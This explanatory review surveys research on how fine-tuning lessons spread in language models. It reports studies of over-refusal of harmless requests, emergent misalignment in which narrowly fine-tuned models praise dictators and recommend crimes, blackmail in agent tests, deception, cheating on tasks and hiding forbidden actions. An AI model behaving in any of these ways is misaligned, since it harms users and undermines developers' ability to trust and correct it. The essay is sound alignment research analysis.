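Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came from a gap in the training data. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety examples were chats in which the assistant had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model may have fallen back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

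The team therefore tried making the chats more varied. They took reinforcement learning exercises with harmful requests and added descriptions of tools and longer, more varied background instructions. They left the user's request unchanged, and the tools were never useful for it. Mixing in these exercises led to a small but significant improvement on the tests of agents' conduct. Because the tools and background instructions changed together, it isn't clear which helped, but it took little effort to teach the model this way that the same standards apply in more settings.

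### Refusals that spread too far

A model can also apply what it learned to cases where it shouldn't. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred examples of safe responses, only 3% of the total, to the fine-tuning data for models such as LLaMA. The models became substantially safer and did about as well as before on standard tests of ability and helpfulness. With too many safety examples, however, they also refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

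A model trained on a small dataset may learn a shortcut instead of the intended rule. Suppose every training request that contains the word "kill" is about violence. The rules "refuse to help with violence" and "refuse when the word 'kill' appears" fit the data equally well, but a model that learned the second would refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Adding a few harmless requests that contain the word, with helpful answers, would separate the two rules, whereas adding more requests about violence would not. A developer who relied on the standard tests might not notice the problem, because few of their questions look dangerous.

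### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much wider spread when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that models trained this way began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment.

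A control experiment rules out the code itself as the cause. When the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The misalignment apparently came from what the examples implied about the assistant, which acts against people when it secretly gives them unsafe code but helps them when it writes that code for a class.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen before the team saw any results.

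Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how much those eight questions miss. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, leaving out test items on the same subject as the training data. For each kind they calculated

shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. If a model gave discriminatory answers 30% of the time before fine-tuning, a shift of 0.18 would raise that to about 43%.

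Fine-tuning on insecure code led to no misaligned answers on the usual eight questions, averaged over the eight models, but discrimination shifted by 0.18 on the same models. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers on the eight questions, 68% still differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. The usual questions gave a fair idea of overall misalignment, but a developer who saw a clean result on them could easily miss a particular fault.

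### Misalignment as overtraining

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that these effects are an avoidable result of training for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two random seeds. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

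Only two of the 12 models became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code versions with both seeds, and three more did so with only one. The misalignment usually appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment, but its behaviour got sharply worse after that. Across the seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Chen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in small language models, whose confidence kept rising after their accuracy levelled off.

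Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't save checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

Early stopping worked much less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned early in training, and stopping early enough to prevent this always meant losing more than a tenth of the task performance. The task itself may partly explain this, since a model that has learned to be reckless about patients will also do badly on test questions about human safety. Untruthfulness, which is less closely related to the medical task, affected seven models and was easier to avoid.

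A developer who uses an alignment test to decide when to stop training can stop too late to keep the model truthful. With one seed, the pretrained-only version of DeepSeek-V3.1 passed the alignment test until step 36, but its truthfulness had already declined around step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task.

The evidence on model size is mixed too. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more affected by insecure code, and only models with more than 200 billion parameters were affected with both seeds. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they didn't test the range where Schreiber and Goldstein saw the strongest effects. Their results do show that a small model isn't necessarily safe, since the most affected model had 14 billion parameters. That model also lost some general ability, which may explain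 part of its score.

### A persona already in the model

Nadaf argues that pretrained models already contain a pattern for a reckless or ill-meaning speaker, and that narrow training activates it. To find this pattern, Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the model's internal activity on the response therefore came from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four subject areas, and the resulting patterns overlapped hundreds of times more than random ones would.

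Nadaf then blocked the pattern while fine-tuning the model on bad advice. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left them at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the pattern can cause misalignment in this model. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on, so the block may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character.

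*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with the same neurons in the base models. It finds that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining.

The evidence that training engages the persona from the first step is weaker. Nadaf calculated how the first update would change the probability of misaligned answers compared with aligned ones. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, insecure code had a stronger effect than the same code presented as educational. But the average difference was only about 7% of the effect that both versions shared, and ordinary chat data had a stronger effect than insecure code. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those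 trained on the educational version, which is the opposite of what Betley's team found in GPT-4o.

Even if training engages the persona immediately, the misconduct could still appear late. In this invented example, each training step raises the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 0.15. The last column gives the expected number of misaligned answers out of 720, the number of answers Schreiber and Goldstein scored for each model.

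| Training step | Log-odds | Chance of a misaligned answer | Expected number in 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.0 | 0.09% | 1 |
| 8 | −5.8 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 20 | −4.0 | 1.8% | 13 |
| 40 | −1.0 | 27% | 194 |

At step 8, a tester would see almost no difference from the original model, although the model has been changing from the start. Stopping there would prevent most of the harm, but a rate of 0.3% still means 3,000 misaligned answers in a million.

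The two explanations therefore differ on whether a model can learn the narrow task without taking on the persona, more than on timing. Large models seem mostly able to do this with insecure code, since they learned nearly all of the task before their conduct changed noticeably. The evidence on bad advice suggests the opposite. The models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical advice became misaligned early, and Nadaf's model couldn't learn to give bad advice at all with the pattern blocked. This may be because giving reckless advice is part of the reckless persona.

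### Why the general lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice can learn to misbehave on other subjects too, even though nothing in the data requires it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Soligo and colleagues, who found that the general solution, misbehaving across subjects, is much easier to reach than the narrow one because it is more efficient and more stable.

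A small invented model shows what efficiency means here. Its score is the log-odds of a reckless answer, and the score depends on two features. One is present in every request for advice and has a value of 2. The other has a value of 1 in medical requests and 0 in all others. Suppose that fine-tuning has to raise the score of medical requests by 4. If g and m are the changes in the weights of the general and medical features, this means that

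2g + m = 4.

Many pairs of g and m satisfy this equation. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so g grows twice as fast as m, and training ends with g = 1.6 and m = 0.8. This raises the score of non-medical requests by 2g = 3.2, almost as much as the score of medical requests. The purely medical solution, with g = 0 and m = 4, fits the training data equally well, but it requires a weight change of length 4, compared with 1.8 for the solution gradient descent reaches.

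If the developers added non-medical requests with good answers, g would have to stay at zero and the model would learn the narrow solution, but it would still be reckless about medicine. Domingues and colleagues warn of a similar problem in real models, where some remedies for emergent misalignment leave models that pass the standard tests but misbehave when triggered by something in the context.

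Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with five different learning rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better conduct on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the training loss fell. Early stopping may still work, because a model's task performance can level off while its loss is still falling. They compared the schedules on only one model and one dataset, so their search doesn't rule out a better schedule.

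### Good behaviour that spreads

The same mechanism should help developers when the data teaches good behaviour, and OpenAI has found evidence that it does. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test for traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this data into ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one given the same amount of training without it.

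The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, including tests of deception, cheating on tasks and harmful advice. Many of these benchmarks measure related things, so the 44 improvements aren't independent, and the count doesn't show how large they were. Still, if the training had no effect, we would expect improvements on only about half of the 53.

In the most relevant result for narrow data, a model trained only on conversations about health also improved on tests of deception, cheating and general misalignment outside health. In another experiment, the training data excluded all health and science conversations, and the model still improved on health questions graded with criteria written by physicians.

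A dataset about one subject can still teach a broad range of conduct, as the health data probably did. A conversation about a doubtful diagnosis can call for honesty, admitting uncertainty and concern for someone's welfare, all of which matter in law or engineering too. The near-test scenarios in Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, varied in their details but all taught the assistant to turn down the same kind of temptation.

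The improvements also resisted some attempts to undo them. Instructions to adopt a harmful character affected the trained model less than the comparison model, while instructions to be more helpful about health worked equally well on both. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a model with the alignment training kept much more of its good behaviour on topics other than health than a model without it. But the model without alignment training had received no reinforcement learning of any kind, so ordinary reinforcement learning may account for some of this resistance.

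### When alignment training doesn't spread

A larger experiment had much less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes three versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents, or 340 million tokens, about AIs that choose the aligned action in a difficult situation. The second trained on as many documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and the third trained on neither set. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without further safety training.

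On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the two sets of documents mostly had similar effects, and on one benchmark the model trained on stories of misaligned AIs behaved better. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average. Although this dataset was more than 100 times larger than Anthropic's advice dataset, its effects generalised less broadly.

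The documents even explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so including reasons isn't always enough. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had better results with a mix of documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Training on this mix cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's results partly agree, since blackmail was one of the few tests on which its aligned documents led to better conduct than its misaligned ones. But the documents, the models and the later training all differed, so it isn't clear why Anthropic's collection had more effect.

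In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives a more pessimistic view from inside Anthropic, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions serious real-world incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. The post was written to explain a research team's priorities, so it reports no rates to compare with OpenAI's 44 benchmarks. But it draws on experience with released models, which have had far more alignment training than the experimental ones.

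A model whose rate of misconduct falls from 5% to 2% on most benchmarks has improved broadly, but it may still behave badly in a context that no benchmark covers. Average improvements are therefore good evidence that a training method helps, but weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

The problem seems easier when developers know which fault to look for. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each training run took about 30 minutes on a single processor. The best methods also reduced the targeted fault on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that training against deception on one test can reduce it on another, but not that the training would prevent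 a fault nobody had thought to test for.

### What decides how far a lesson spreads

Dataset size seems to matter less than what the examples imply about the assistant. In the security-course experiment, changing the apparent intent behind the same code removed most of the broad misalignment. In Anthropic's near-test transcripts, adding ethical reasons to the same good action increased the benefit. In both cases, the model seems to have learned more from why the assistant acted than from what it did.

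The instruction before a training response can also change what a model learns from it. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when the responses came after an instruction to be ruthless. An assistant that behaves well despite such an instruction shows a stronger commitment to good behaviour than one that was under no pressure. Conversely, a model seems to have less reason to associate bad conduct with its own character if an instruction asked for it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which inoculation prompting, which adds instructions of this kind during training, cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, though targeted prompts could still bring much of it back.

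There is weaker evidence that variety makes a lesson spread further. Nadaf compared a model trained on bad advice and code from four subjects with models trained on the same total amount from one subject. The four-subject model gave broadly misaligned answers 27% of the time, while the single-subject models averaged 15%, though this difference could be chance. A model trained on good examples from the same four subjects gave such answers only 1% of the time. So variety may strengthen a lesson, but whether the lesson is good or bad depends on the content of the examples.

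The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends varying both the decisions in the examples and the contexts around them. Developers could include the high-stakes choices they worry about most, such as whether an AI should help a user copy it to a place its developer doesn't control, instead of hoping that good conduct in small tasks will extend to those choices. The essay offers no experiments, but the gain from adding unused tools supports varying the context. The essay also warns that such training could fail if it conflicts with everything else the model has learned. For example, a model trained mainly to seek power, and then briefly trained to describe itself as a helpful assistant, might reason its way back to seeking power.

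Similarity between prompts also matters, though people can't always see it. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on training and test prompts before fine-tuning. The more the activity overlapped, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the model's responses to those prompts. A question about health and a question about engineering may look unrelated to a person but produce similar activity in the model. Developers could use such measurements to guess which other prompts the training will affect, but they would still need to test the model's behaviour on them.

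Finally, models can learn accidental features of the examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misaligned and then trained them on good examples. The misalignment disappeared after only a few examples, but a difference in length between the good and bad responses explained most of this effect. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the models could become misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Developers who write a small dataset should check whether good and bad responses differ in length, format or tone. They should also keep whole kinds of situation out of training for the final test, just as a hospital model needs testing at hospitals that supplied none of its data.
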